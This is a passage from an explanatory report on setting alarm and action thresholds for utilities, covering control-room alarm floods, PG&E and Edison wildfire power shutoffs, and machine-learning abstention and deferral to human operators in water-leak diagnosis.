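People also disagree about costs, and some costs, such as a night without heating for someone who is ill, have no market price. The manager doesn't always need an exact figure. In the pipe example, digging up the whole batch is worthwhile only if C_miss is above 22,000, so two colleagues who estimate it at 30,000 and 60,000 would both choose to dig. If their estimates are 16,000 and 36,000, the decision depends on which estimate they accept, and more work on the detector won't resolve that disagreement.

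Repeated false alarms can also make people pay less attention to later alarms. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton interrupted people at a task with alarms that were sometimes false. Most participants' response rates roughly matched the share of alarms that were true. If a duty manager responded to the 585 pipe alarms in this way and chose which to follow up at random, she would follow up about 15% of them and find 14 of the 90 leaks. Lowering the threshold to catch more leaks could therefore leave more leaks unrepaired.

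Working professionals don't always behave this way. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed nearly 500 warnings that aircraft were too close, 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored true ones or reacted later. Controllers can check a warning against the radar picture, and they had often acted before the warning appeared. A second source of information may similarly protect utility operators, but neither study involved utilities, so the size of the effect in a control room is uncertain.

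### Millions of alarms in an Australian control room

Each control-room alarm takes an operator only seconds, but there can be thousands of them. *Global Power System Transformation Research Topic 3* (2023), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes an attempt to reduce this load. The researchers came from RMIT University, the electricity research institute EPRI, and AEMO, which operates Australia's main electricity market. They developed their methods on 5.78 million synthetic alarms representing one month, then tried most of the methods on a month of AEMO's own alarms.

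The real month contained 22 million alarms, an average of about 500 a minute, with peaks of up to 3,500. Chattering alarms made up 77% of the total, meaning the same alarm appeared more than six times in a minute, typically because a status kept switching between on and off. Operators may see far fewer alarms because AEMO's system hides low-priority ones before they reach the screen (Kelly, 2024, *Global Power System Transformation Research Topic 3 Control Room of the Future*).

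Chattering alarms are a good place to start because reducing them needs no difficult trade-off. A single line with a counter would give the operator the same information as 50 repeats. Removing every chattering alarm would still leave about 5 million others in the month, or more than 100 a minute, and someone would have to decide which of those should interrupt the operator.

The researchers also trained a neural network to recognise spikes, which are minutes with far more alarms than the preceding half hour. It found 214 of 285 spikes and wrongly flagged only one ordinary minute. But a statistical rule had supplied the labels, so the test measured how well the network reproduced that rule, not whether it could find faults on the grid.

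In follow-up work, Kelly's team compared alarms with AEMO's incident records and found that some major incidents had caused no large spike in alarms. One event in June was serious enough for AEMO to log it as outside the failures it normally plans for, yet alarms hardly rose. An operator who relied on the number of alarms would have missed it, and a filter that kept only periods with many alarms could have hidden the few there were.

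The team then trained a model to identify which alarms belonged to an incident. It was right about 93% of the time on 82 test records, but 66 of those records were unrelated to any incident, so a model that always predicted "no incident" would have scored 80%. The reported accuracy doesn't separate misses from false alarms, so nobody could use it to choose a threshold. The studies also didn't measure how many alarms an operator can handle before overlooking an important one.

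The number of alarms operators must handle is likely to grow. The number of generating companies dealing with the control centre of Transgrid, an Australian network company, more than quadrupled between 2015 and 2024. A limit on alarms per piece of equipment that was tolerable ten years ago can let through more alarms than operators can handle once there is much more equipment.

### How fire weather becomes a power shutoff

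California's utilities face the same trade-off with much higher stakes. In strong wind, a branch or broken part can make a power line throw sparks into dry grass. The utilities therefore sometimes switch lines off before a windstorm, knowing that thousands of customers will lose power and that most likely no fire would have started.

PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission* (2026) explains how the utility, which serves much of northern and central California, decided on a shutoff on 15 July 2026. For local distribution lines, PG&E first checks whether the weather and vegetation meet these minimum conditions:

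| Measure | Minimum condition |
|---|---|
| Sustained wind | Above 19 mph |
| Relative humidity | Below 30% |
| Moisture in small dead twigs | Below 9% |
| Moisture in thicker dead branches | Below 12% |
| Satellite index of green vegetation | Below 0.36 |
| Probability that a fire would become catastrophic | Above 0.20 |

If the initial criteria are met, PG&E examines each area of 0.7 square kilometres more closely. One machine-learning model, trained on more than 650,000 past outages, estimates the probability that the weather will cause an outage. Another estimates the probability that such an outage will ignite a fire. PG&E multiplies these probabilities to get the ignition probability, then combines it with the probability that a fire would become catastrophic.

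In a hypothetical case, a stretch of line has a 2% chance of an outage in a given hour, 3% of such outages start a fire, and 30% of those fires become catastrophic. The chance of a catastrophic fire in that hour is then 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600. By the cost formula, a shutoff is worthwhile only if the fire would do at least about 5,600 times as much harm as the shutoff. That ratio is plausible for a fire that could destroy a town.

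PG&E considers a shutoff when its combined score exceeds 6. The score can't be a plain probability because it can exceed 1, so outsiders can't use it to work out how heavily PG&E weighs a needless shutoff against a fire. Unresolved problems with trees or equipment raise the score and can also justify a shutoff on their own. PG&E may also cut power where a line is unlikely to fail if simulations show flames above 10 feet and a fire spreading faster than about 0.4 mph. This rule is meant to cover rare causes that are hard to forecast, such as animals or flying debris.

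The report's flowchart shows PG&E turning off power if any one criterion is met, but according to the text, no single threshold requires a shutoff. The two are consistent if the criteria determine which circuits are sent to a person for a decision. PG&E chose the threshold values using 31 years of climate data, past fires and studies of how different criteria would have changed the number of shutoffs and affected customers. It therefore considered the harm from outages when it set the thresholds, long before the July forecast.

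High-voltage transmission lines need an extra check because switching one off pushes its power onto others. PG&E estimates the risk at each tower and reviews the plan with the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid. This process can take hours and change which lines PG&E switches off.

### Who gives the order, and how PG&E weighs the outage

PG&E's lead meteorologist summarises the forecasts, including those from federal agencies, for an officer-in-charge, who makes the decision. From 12 hours before a planned shutoff, the meteorologists rely increasingly on weather stations, cameras and observers in the field. In July, the National Weather Service office for Los Angeles issued a fire-weather warning for part of the area, while the Hanford and Monterey offices decided against one.

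Waiting for a clearer forecast reduces needless shutoffs but leaves customers less time to prepare. The July weather changed too late for PG&E to notify local authorities the usual 48 to 72 hours ahead. It warned 7,790 customers, then told 2,618 of them that their power would stay on. A warning is much less disruptive than an outage, so it makes sense to send one at a lower probability than a shutoff would require.

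For each circuit, PG&E also divides the harm from a possible wildfire by the harm from the outage. A ratio above one supports a shutoff. The wildfire figure counts deaths and destroyed buildings in an eight-hour simulation. The outage figure includes the number of customers affected, the duration and the financial cost, with extra weight for vulnerable customers. PG&E estimates outage deaths using a rate per million customer-minutes from earlier shutoffs and large blackouts, such as the one after Superstorm Sandy. Applying that rate to a short summer outage is an uncertain extrapolation, but leaving those deaths out would give them no weight.

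The inputs that PG&E lists for this ratio don't include the probability of ignition. If the calculation leaves it out, a ratio of one is not the break-even point in the cost formula. Suppose an outage would do 1 million of harm, a fire would do 500 million, and the line has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting such a fire. The ratio is 500, which strongly favours a shutoff, but the expected fire damage is 500,000, half the harm from the outage. PG&E's earlier steps screen for ignition probability, but circuits with a low probability can still qualify under the fire-behaviour criterion.

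In July the ratio exceeded one on all 24 distribution circuits under consideration and on one of two transmission lines. The other line had no customers and no fire data. PG&E's meteorologist may recommend a shutoff even when the ratio is below one, because an eight-hour simulation can seriously understate a fire that burns for days. This exception is sensible, but it can only add shutoffs. A careful procedure would also specify when an officer may leave a line on despite a high ratio.

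Two state bodies oversee these choices. The Public Utilities Commission requires utilities to explain after each shutoff why the benefits outweighed the risks and which alternatives they considered. The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety (Energy Safety) reviews their wildfire plans in advance. It sent PG&E's 2026–2028 plan back with 12 critical issues, including insufficient support for how PG&E decides which parts of the grid to strengthen. Energy Safety (2026) approved the plan in February after public comment. The review gives people outside the company a chance to challenge the method, but approval of a three-year plan doesn't show that a score of 6 is the right limit.

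### A shutoff with no fire

PG&E cut power to 5,186 customers in July, including 151 in its programme for people with medical needs. It used switching and temporary generators to keep power on for about 22,800 others. Weather stations near the affected lines recorded gusts of up to 55 mph. Crews patrolled the lines before restoring power and found no wind damage or hazards, such as branches caught in the wires.

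A power shutoff after which a patrol finds no damage can't be counted as a false alarm in the way a dry trench can. A dry trench shows that the pipe was sound, but a line without power can't start a fire, so the utility can't observe whether one would have started. Damage found on patrol suggests that a live line might have sparked. Finding no damage is weaker evidence that it wouldn't have, because a branch can touch a wire for a moment and blow away.

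The prediction was also only that a fire might start. Suppose that one shutoff in 100 prevents a catastrophe and that this is enough to justify the other 99. There is then an 82% chance that none of the first 20 shutoffs will prevent one, so the utility would learn little from such a run about whether its threshold was too low.

A utility could use this reasoning to excuse every shutoff it makes, so it should decide in advance what evidence would count against its threshold. It can check whether the forecast wind arrived, since a calm day is a forecasting error. It can count damage and hazards over many shutoffs and test whether they are more common where scores were higher. It can also study similar lines that stayed on in similar weather, where faults and fires can still be observed. If high-scoring lines turn out to be no more dangerous than the rest, the scores don't justify the outages.

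### When the lines stay on

The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 show how hard it is to count misses. Southern California Edison's *SCE PSPS Post Event Report* (2025) describes a shutoff earlier that month as the largest in the utility's history, and about 350,000 of its customers had no power by 8 January, according to California State Assembly figures. But four transmission lines through Eaton Canyon were still live, according to a letter that Southern California Edison (2025) sent to its regulator. The Eaton fire started in the canyon on the evening of 7 January.

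Edison told reporters that it usually considered switching off transmission lines at winds of 60 to 80 mph and that its readings had been lower, ArcaMax reported. At about 6 p.m., minutes before the first report of the fire, the National Weather Service recorded a gust of 59 mph at Edison's monitoring site in the canyon. Edison's limits aren't comparable with PG&E's 19 mph, which is only a first filter for sustained wind, but they do illustrate a weakness of any limit based on wind alone. C_miss is much higher when the vegetation is dry and a town lies downwind, so a lower wind speed should justify a shutoff.

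Switching off the lines would also have been risky. A 2022 study by the state's grid operator found that cutting a handful of key lines, including some through the canyon, could affect 900 to 1,000 megawatts (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Experts told the newspaper that the extra load could make the remaining lines heat up, sag and perhaps start a fire elsewhere. The needless shutoff in the cost formula can therefore be dangerous as well as inconvenient, and the risk on one line depends on what happens to the others.

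County and state investigators concluded after 18 months that arcing on an out-of-service Southern California Edison tower caused the 2025 Eaton fire, according to the Los Angeles County Fire Department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases the Investigative Reports* (2026). The fire killed 19 people and destroyed or damaged more than 9,000 homes and businesses. KSL's *Southern California Edison tower sparked devastating LA County's Eaton fire, report finds* adds that burning material fell from the tower after two bursts of arcing and ignited the vegetation in about 12 seconds. Edison said it was reviewing the findings, and its spokesperson told KIRO 7 that many factors besides the ignition determine how far a fire spreads (*Utility's idle transmission tower caused 2025 Eaton fire that killed 19*).

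The finding about the tower doesn't by itself show that switching off the live lines nearby would have prevented the fire. It also concerns equipment that a shutoff threshold wouldn't normally cover, since operators have no reason to switch off a line that is already out of service, so a model could have scored every live line accurately and still missed the danger.

Other cases from that day are equally hard to classify. Edison left most circuits switched on in Altadena, the town below the canyon. NPR (2025) found that firefighters went there at least 35 times that day because of fallen or arcing wires, 30 of them before 6 p.m. Those calls are evidence that local lines were dangerous, even though investigators traced the Eaton fire to the tower. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California Edison equipment likely caused Hurst fire in Sylmar, report says* (2025), Edison told its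 regulator that its equipment might have been involved in the smaller Hurst fire, after hardware on a tower came apart and wires fell. This was the company's preliminary statement, not an investigator's conclusion.

The city's own utility reportedly did not switch off power lines before the Pacific Palisades fire, as Von Kaenel, Begert and colleagues noted at the time. Investigators later traced the fire to a smaller one that someone had deliberately lit six days earlier, though a trial in June 2026 ended without a verdict. If the investigators are right, a shutoff would not have prevented the ignition, even though a large fire near live lines looks like a clear case of a missed warning.

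### Who sets the threshold and who may change it

The people who build a model should supply the probabilities and explain how reliable they are. They shouldn't decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, because their data can't determine how much a night without power matters compared with a small chance of losing a town. For leaks, a manager responsible for both the digging budget and the lost water should make that decision. If she answers for only one of them, she has a reason to set the threshold to favor it.

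For power shutoffs, a senior executive should propose the threshold and a regulator should approve the method in public. The ratio affects both the households that lose power and those at risk of fire, and neither group can choose another electricity network. The utility should publish the ratio that its threshold implies, because people can debate that more meaningfully than a score of 6.

During an event, the officer-in-charge should be able to depart from the threshold in either direction for a particular circuit, recording the reason at the time. An operator who learns of a fallen live wire should be able to cut the power immediately. Neither action should change the standing threshold, because a new number would also apply to circuits nobody had looked at, and it would be hard to work out afterwards which rule had been in force. If a failed sensor or an unfamiliar kind of storm makes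 the scores useless, the officer can suspend them and decide by hand until the event is over. If a supervisor silences a chattering alarm, that change should also expire automatically.

A review after each event should check the individual decisions, but one event is a poor reason to move the threshold. A terrible fire creates pressure to lower it, and an unpopular outage creates pressure to raise it, even if the original balance was sound. A full review at least once a year, before the fire season, can draw on many events. PG&E retrains its outage and ignition models every year, which is another reason for an annual review. If a new version gives higher scores for the same weather, keeping the limit at 6 causes more shutoffs, so the utility has in effect lowered its threshold without deciding to.

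Changes in the costs, the base rate or the network should also trigger a review. The state's three-year planning cycle is too slow for this on its own, and Energy Safety's *2026-28 Base Wildfire Mitigation Plans (WMP)* already lists a decision from June 2026 on Edison's request to amend its plan. Utilities can review leak thresholds less often, perhaps twice a year, with an extra review when repair prices jump or a dry summer makes water scarce. Control-room alarm limits need a review whenever new equipment comes into service, because each new substation adds alarms to the same few screens.

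## When the system should decline to recommend

The cost formula covered two options, digging now or leaving the pipe alone, and required a calibrated probability of a leak. When the evidence is too weak to provide one, the software can abstain, meaning it explicitly declines to recommend either option. An abstention differs from a low score because it leaves open whether there is a leak, whereas a pipe section with a score of 0.02 is probably sound. If a utility displays both as "no recommendation", the manager can't tell them apart.

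### The trade between coverage and precision

Coverage is the share of events on which the system recommends an action instead of abstaining. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, tested a classifier that sorted small photographs into ten categories and got about 6.5% of them wrong. When it answered only the cases in which it was most confident, the error rate fell to 4.9% at 96% coverage and 0.9% at 78.6% coverage. Plotting the error rate at every level of coverage gives a risk–coverage curve, which shows how many answers a user has to give up for each gain in accuracy.

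*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a trade-off between errors and coverage, the share of cases in which the system makes a recommendation. The first sets a maximum error rate and then maximises coverage, which suits a utility with a strict limit on dry trenches. The second sets a minimum coverage and then minimises errors, which suits a utility whose staff can examine only 50 doubtful events a week.

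A cautious setting can waste a lot of human work. *RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) tested a classifier for defects in steel surfaces. The classifier sent an image to a person if its confidence was below 0.90 or if its top two answers were less than 0.10 apart. It handled 33 of about 270 test images itself, all correctly. But it was right on more than 99% of the images even without abstention, so people would have had to check about 237 images to catch two errors. The 33 correct answers are also weak evidence of perfect accuracy, because the 95% interval for the true rate is 89.4 to 100%.

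### Three methods and their guarantees

The simplest method, a reject option, has the system decline to recommend when a single confidence score falls below a threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv choose the threshold using past cases with known answers. For each of several thresholds, their algorithm counts the errors among cases that score above it and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. It looks for the threshold that lets the system answer the most cases while keeping that upper estimate below the target. The error rate among answered cases will then stay below the target with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%, provided that old and new cases are independent draws from the same distribution. The method needs many cases. Even for a threshold fixed in advance, a utility needs about 300 correct recommendations in a row to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are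 wrong.

A reject option does not account for who will take over. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) argues that the choice to hand over a decision should also depend on that person's expertise and weaknesses, and calls this approach learning to defer. Suppose the software is right about a type of event 70% of the time. It should defer to a technician who is right 90% of the time but not to one who is right 60% of the time, even though its own confidence is the same in both cases. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier together with a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer.

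Their method is consistent, meaning roughly that training leads to the best possible division of work if there is enough data and the model is flexible enough. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves a related result for several experts, where the quality of the division depends on how well the software estimates each expert's accuracy. Neither result limits the number of errors in a particular year. A utility would also need records of its technicians' decisions in cases whose cause later became clear, and the technicians would have to stay about as accurate as they were in those cases.

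Conformal methods use past cases to put a margin of error around any model's output. Suppose a utility has 99 past leaks with known locations. For each one, it records how badly the model's output fitted the true district. For a 90% guarantee, it takes the 90th smallest of these misfit values as the limit. When a new leak occurs, the software lists every district whose misfit is within the limit. The list will contain the true district at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is, although a poor model will produce long lists. The software can recommend a search when the list has one district and abstain when it has several.

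The 90% guarantee applies to all new leaks together, so it may not hold for the leaks with short lists. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) notes that selected cases no longer match the calibration cases statistically, and modifies the method to correct for this. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) offers one guarantee on the total harm from all actions and another on the average harm per action. Limiting the total to 1% of 1,000 events would allow ten wrong digs on average, so if the system recommended only 20 digs, half could be wrong. A utility that wants most of its digs to find a leak needs the limit on average harm per action.

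Standard conformal guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that shuffling new cases together with the calibration cases would make no statistical difference. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) warn in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that real deployments often violate this assumption, for instance when conditions drift, and they reduce the effect by giving some past cases more weight than others. Correlations between cases can also violate the assumption, according to *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023).

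*Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) calculates how far the guarantee can fall for one such method. It measures the gap between old and new conditions as the largest difference in any event's probability under the two. If the guarantee is 90% under unchanged conditions, an average gap of 0.1 lowers the guaranteed share to 70%, though the true share may be higher. A drought or a new pumping schedule could cause such a gap, and the utility couldn't estimate its size until crews had confirmed enough new leaks.

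### From a pressure drop to a decision

None of these methods explains why a particular dig is justified. Mu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable abstention makes AI leak diagnosis accountable in urban water distribution networks*, built a system that does. It treats a leak, a surge in demand, a faulty sensor and a wrongly set valve as possible causes of an unusual pressure reading, and it allows that nothing worth acting on may have happened.

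1. The software compares the pressure at each sensor with its normal value.
2. It simulates the explanations in a hydraulic model, which calculates flows and pressures throughout the network. For leaks, it tries different junctions and leak rates in every zone and keeps the best fit for each zone. For a demand surge it raises consumption across a zone, and for a valve error it closes a pipe. A faulty sensor needs no simulation, because its reading should be odd while its neighbours stay normal.
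3. It compares each predicted pattern with the readings. An explanation that can't reproduce them loses nearly all its probability. The software also penalises explanations with more adjustable parts, because a leak of any size at any junction could otherwise imitate a demand surge.
4. It applies six checks and recommends a dig only if the case passes all of them.

| Check | Requirement in the main test |
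|---|---|
| Existence | A leak is the leading explanation, and leaks in all zones together have a probability of at least 50% |
| Region | The suspected area has at most 60 junctions |
| Margin | The leading explanation is at least 12 percentage points ahead of the next |
| Alternatives | The next explanation has a probability of at most 20% |
| Fit | The simulated leak matches the readings to within about three times the expected noise |
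| Safety | The recommendation implies no unsafe operation |

If a case fails because two zones fit about equally well, the software selects three unmetered junctions for more measurements. It picks those where the remaining leak explanations predict the most different pressures, then repeats the comparison with the new readings. If the case still fails, the software makes no recommendation and passes a file to a person. A language model can review the numbers and block a recommendation, but it can't approve one that failed a check.

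One leak from a public benchmark shows why separate checks are useful. The software put the probability of a leak at 98%, but its leading explanation was only 2 points ahead of the next most likely one. A rule based on the probability of a leak alone would have sent a crew to the wrong zone, but a check on the margin between the two explanations prevented this.

### Results with the abstentions included

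The main test used EXA7, a simulated network with 381 junctions, 15 zones and 30 pressure sensors. Of its 550 events, 300 were leaks and 250 had other causes. The system recommended action on 223 events (40.5% coverage) and named the right zone of a real leak in 214 of them, a precision of 96.0% (95% interval 92.5 to 98.1%). It made no correct recommendation for 86 of the 300 leaks. This is more worrying than the coverage, because the system had no reason to act on the 250 events that weren't leaks.

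Testing rival explanations would have prevented many unnecessary digs. Among 250 events that weren't leaks, the full system would have sent a crew to one. When a leak was the only explanation it could consider, it would have sent crews to 50 of them.

The six checks were no more accurate than a simpler method trained on correct answers. A threshold on one calibrated score was right in 160 of 161 actions, while the checks were right in 140 of 143 at a similar level of coverage. The better argument for the checks is that they don't require a collection of past events with confirmed causes, and that every abstention comes with a reason.

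Setting the limits in the checks still requires weighing wrong actions against missed correct ones. On an extended set of 850 simulated events, lowering the limit for the runner-up from 20% to 10% raised precision from 93.6% to 99.1% and cut the number of actions from 391 to 337. This prevented about 22 wrong actions and about 32 correct ones.

Mu and colleagues then tried L-Town, a public benchmark with 33 leaks. Its organisers had generated the pressure data from an altered copy of the network model, so the model the software used contained errors. The software accepted 4 leaks and placed all 4 in the right zone, but with so few cases the 95% interval for its accuracy is 39.8 to 100%. The table shows the results that a single threshold on the probability of a leak would have given at different settings.

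| Leaks acted on | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 100% |
| 4 | 12% | 75% |
| 5 | 15% | 80% |
| 9 | 27% | 56% |
| 17 | 52% | 29% |
| 33 | 100% | 15% |

At four actions, the six checks beat the single threshold by one leak, which is too little to show that they are better in general.

Some of the 29 abstentions also reflected a wrong diagnosis more than a lack of evidence. In six of them, the software put the probability of a leak at about zero and assigned nearly all the probability to another explanation. Yet the pressure at the most affected sensor had changed by 0.6 to 1.0 metres (engineers express pressure as the height of a column of water), more than in three of the four accepted leaks. The software avoided a wrong dig, but it would have given an operator a confident but false explanation.

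### Why a better algorithm would not justify most digs

The last test started from real repairs in a network called City D. A Chinese utility supplied a model of the network and a list of 256 leak repairs from 2025, of which 194 had usable locations. The system recommended 5 excavations, and 3 were in the right district (60%, 95% interval 14.7 to 94.7%). It also recommended an excavation in one of 50 simulated cases without a leak. With a stricter setting, the system avoided that false alarm but recommended no excavations.

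These leaks hardly changed the pressure. The median leak lost about 0.1 litres per second, a twentieth of the extra flow in the Mill Lane example. Even at the junction where each leak had its greatest effect, the median change was 0.0023 metres, and at the 23 sensors it was 0.0019 metres. The assumed measurement noise was 0.15 metres. The researchers set the threshold for acting on a signal at three times the noise, or 0.45 metres, and only one of the 194 leaks would have reached it at any junction.

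Averaging reduces noise, but slowly. To make the median signal three times the noise at one gauge, a utility would need about 38,000 independent readings, which would take a century at one per night. The researchers calculated that even with a gauge at each of the 541 junctions, and with readings combined optimally and averaged over typically five nights, only 17 of the 194 leaks would have been clear enough. A better algorithm couldn't justify most digs from pressure readings, because the readings contain too little information. The noise figure is an assumption, but even the 0.05 metres used for EXA7 is more than 20 times the median signal.

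Measuring the flow into each district helped much more, because a leak raises that flow by the amount of water it loses. The researchers assumed that each night's meter reading had an uncertainty of 0.1 litres per second, and they averaged the readings over the period of each repair order, typically five nights. Over five nights, the software could detect a rise of about 0.15 litres per second. It named a district for 85 of the 194 repairs, and all 85 were right (95% interval 95.8 to 100%). This is good enough to send a crew with listening equipment, but a district is far too large to dig up.

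The main weakness is that the researchers simulated the pressures and flows for these 194 leaks instead of measuring them. They simulated each leak at its recorded repair location, using the same hydraulic model that the software used for diagnosis, and added random noise. In a real network, the model gets some valve positions wrong, customers' night use varies and meters drift. The perfect record on districts is therefore probably optimistic. The information limit is more convincing, because these complications would usually make a small leak even harder to detect. Mu and colleagues describe a trial on live measurements as the decisive next step.

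### People receive the hardest cases

Abstention can leave people with the hardest cases and the least evidence. For example, leak-detection software might handle the large leaks and refer to an operator those that change the pressure by only two millimetres. If the operator sees only the same readings, they have no more evidence than the software had.

Some experimental evidence supports this objection. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people to look for animals in photographs on which a model had deferred. Without seeing the model's guess, they correctly judged 66.3% of the photographs that the model would have got right and 50.5% of those it would have got wrong, the latter no better than chance. Telling people that the model had deferred raised their overall accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%, perhaps because they looked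 harder. Showing them the model's guess made them less accurate.

Telling people that the system has abstained can also mislead them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. The software showed predictions for some causes but withheld all of its wrong predictions and a few correct ones, telling the clinician that it had deferred.

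| Condition | Needed treatments not given | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 42% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions prevented the rise in unneeded treatment but not the rise in missed treatment. The clinicians may have taken a missing prediction for a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that a missing prediction didn't mean that. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was not designed to test that difference.

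Neither experiment involved a utility, and clinicians may feel more pressure to be accurate with real patients. Still, an operator could easily read "no recommendation for this district" as "no leak in this district", especially if the software has just flagged the district next to it.

The objection to passing abstentions to a person is strongest when she has only the evidence that the software had. It is much weaker when she can telephone the customer or send a technician to listen at a valve. A utility should therefore pass abstentions to someone who has the time and authority to obtain new evidence, and should not send more than that person can handle. If no such person is available, it is better to schedule another measurement than to ask someone to approve a guess.

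### What the handover must contain

When the system built by Mu and colleagues abstains, it passes on the surviving explanations and the reason for each failed check. No operators took part in the study, so it doesn't show whether such a file helps. For Mill Lane, a usable version might look like this, with invented figures:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Undecided; a leak remains possible |
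| Surviving explanations | Leak north of the bridge 44%, leak south of the bridge 42%, new night-time demand 10% |
| Ruled out | Sensor fault, because three neighbouring sensors show the same change |
| Failed checks | Lead of 2 points (12 required); runner-up at 42% (limit 20%) |
| Most useful next measurement | Tonight's pressure at the hydrant by the bridge, where the two leak explanations differ by 0.5 metres |
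| If nobody decides by noon on Thursday | A technician listens at both sections |

The operator can see from the failed check what kind of problem she has. If two zones are nearly tied, a reading between them may settle the matter. If no explanation fits the readings, the hydraulic model may be wrong about that part of the network, and someone should check the valves before taking more pressure readings. The file should also include the reasons for ruling out an explanation. In the six L-Town cases where the software dismissed a real leak, an operator could have challenged those reasons.

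The suggested measurement should distinguish between the remaining explanations, and the handover should include what each possible result would mean. The benefit may be modest. On a simulated set that included very small leaks, readings from junctions chosen by the software raised the share of leaks placed in the right zone from 70.5% to 74.5%, compared with 71.3% for randomly chosen junctions. On the main set, these readings made no difference on average. A call to the workshop might be more useful than any of these readings, but the software can suggest it only if someone has entered the workshop in its data.

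The handover also needs a deadline and a default action, because otherwise the leak keeps running if nobody responds when the system abstains. Whether to show the percentages at all is a screen design question, and the photograph experiment gives some reason for caution.

### Counting leaks missed during abstention

Precision ignores every event on which the system abstains, so a system that acted once a year and was right would have 100% precision. A utility should count a real leak as a miss whenever the system abstained on it, even if abstaining was reasonable. By that rule, the system missed 29 of the 33 leaks in L-Town. On EXA7, the 86 leaks without a correct recommendation may include a few for which the system named the wrong zone. Each wrong zone means a false alarm where the crew digs and an unrepaired leak elsewhere, and the utility should record both.

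The record of each abstention should also include what people did next. If a technician finds the leak the following night, the utility has still caught a leak that the software missed. Water lost between the abstention and the repair is still a consequence of abstaining, so the record should include both dates.

In live service, often nobody digs after the software abstains, so the utility has to look for the leaks it missed. It can compare each later burst or repair with earlier abstentions nearby, but this finds only the leaks that eventually came to light. It can also investigate a random sample of abstentions. Suppose the software abstains on 600 events in a year, and crews investigate 60 of them and find 6 leaks. The best estimate is then 60 leaks in total, with a 95% interval of roughly 20 to 120. The sample has to be random because if crews chose the most suspicious cases, the estimate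 would probably be too high.

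## Showing uncertainty and policy choices on the screen

When software abstains, the manager at least learns that the evidence is weak. A ranked list gives every asset a definite place and looks the same whether the evidence for that place is strong or weak.

### Two groups of pipes

Suppose a utility can afford to replace only one of two groups of old water pipes. Group A had 4 failures in 100 pipe-years (for example, 20 pipes over five years). Group B had 3 failures in 100 pipe-years. The software ranks A above B.

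To judge how well the data support this order, we can assume that each group has a constant failure rate and that every rate was equally likely before anyone saw the data (a uniform prior). Given the data, A's failure rate follows a gamma distribution with shape 5, and B's follows one with shape 4. Each shape is one more than the group's number of failures.

There is a shortcut for comparing the two. A gamma distribution with shape 5 also describes the wait for the fifth event in a random stream, and one with shape 4 describes the wait for the fourth. If streams A and B run at the same speed, each new event is equally likely to come from either, like a coin toss. A's wait is longer if B's fourth event comes before A's fifth, which happens exactly when at least 4 of the first 8 events come from B. The chance that A has the higher failure rate is therefore the chance of at least 4 heads in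 8 tosses:

(70 + 56 + 28 + 8 + 1) / 256 = 163 / 256 ≈ 0.64

There is a 36% chance that the list has the two groups in the wrong order. With ten times as much data and the same observed rates (40 and 30 failures in 1,000 pipe-years), the chance would still be 12%.

For a longer list, the software can draw one plausible rate for each group and rank the groups by those rates, then repeat this 10,000 times. If crews can reach 60 groups, and a group ranks in the top 60 in 7,000 of the draws, the estimated probability that it belongs on the work list is 70%.

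Statisticians have also developed confidence sets for ranks. *csranks* (2024) applies them to mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of school students. With about 95% confidence, the United Kingdom's true rank is between 7 and 23. The ranges are wide in the middle of the table and narrower at the ends, where Mexico and Chile could each occupy only two places. If a utility's budget runs out partway down its list, the cut-off may therefore fall where the order is least reliable. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) warns that exact ranks can direct resources to a hospital whose top position is unstable, and the same could happen with pipes.

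*csranks* distinguishes a range for one item's rank from a set of ranges that hold for the whole ranking at once. An engineer asking about a single pipe needs the first, but a manager approving the entire programme needs the second, because about ten of 200 separate 95% ranges would probably be wrong.

### What an operator has to be able to inspect

The table lists six things that could change the decision about the two groups, with invented details.

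| Item | In this case | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with its interval | Plausible failures per 100 pipe-years: 1.6 to 10.2 for A, 1.1 to 8.8 for B (95% intervals) | First screen |
| Stability of rank | A has the higher rate with 64% probability | First screen |
| Age and gaps of the data | The contractor's repair log for B stops in March | One step away, with a flag on the first screen if the gap could change the decision |
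| Cases unlike the training data | Eight pipes in B have a new lining that is absent from the training data | One step away, with the same kind of flag |
| Rival explanations | A faulty pressure valve could have caused some of A's failures | First screen if the rival needs a different action, with the details one step away |
| Evidence that would change the recommendation | Two more failures in B would put it first | First screen |

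The intervals depend on the assumption that failures are independent. If two of A's four failures happened in the same frost, the four together are weaker evidence than four independent failures, and A's interval should be wider. An engineer can find this out only if they can open the failure dates in one step.

Rival explanations include rival forecasts, such as the seven that ERCOT averages. Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025), in *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, point out that different forecasts draw on different assumptions and knowledge. If six models predict a quiet evening and one predicts a shortage, the operator should be able to see the assumptions behind the seventh forecast.

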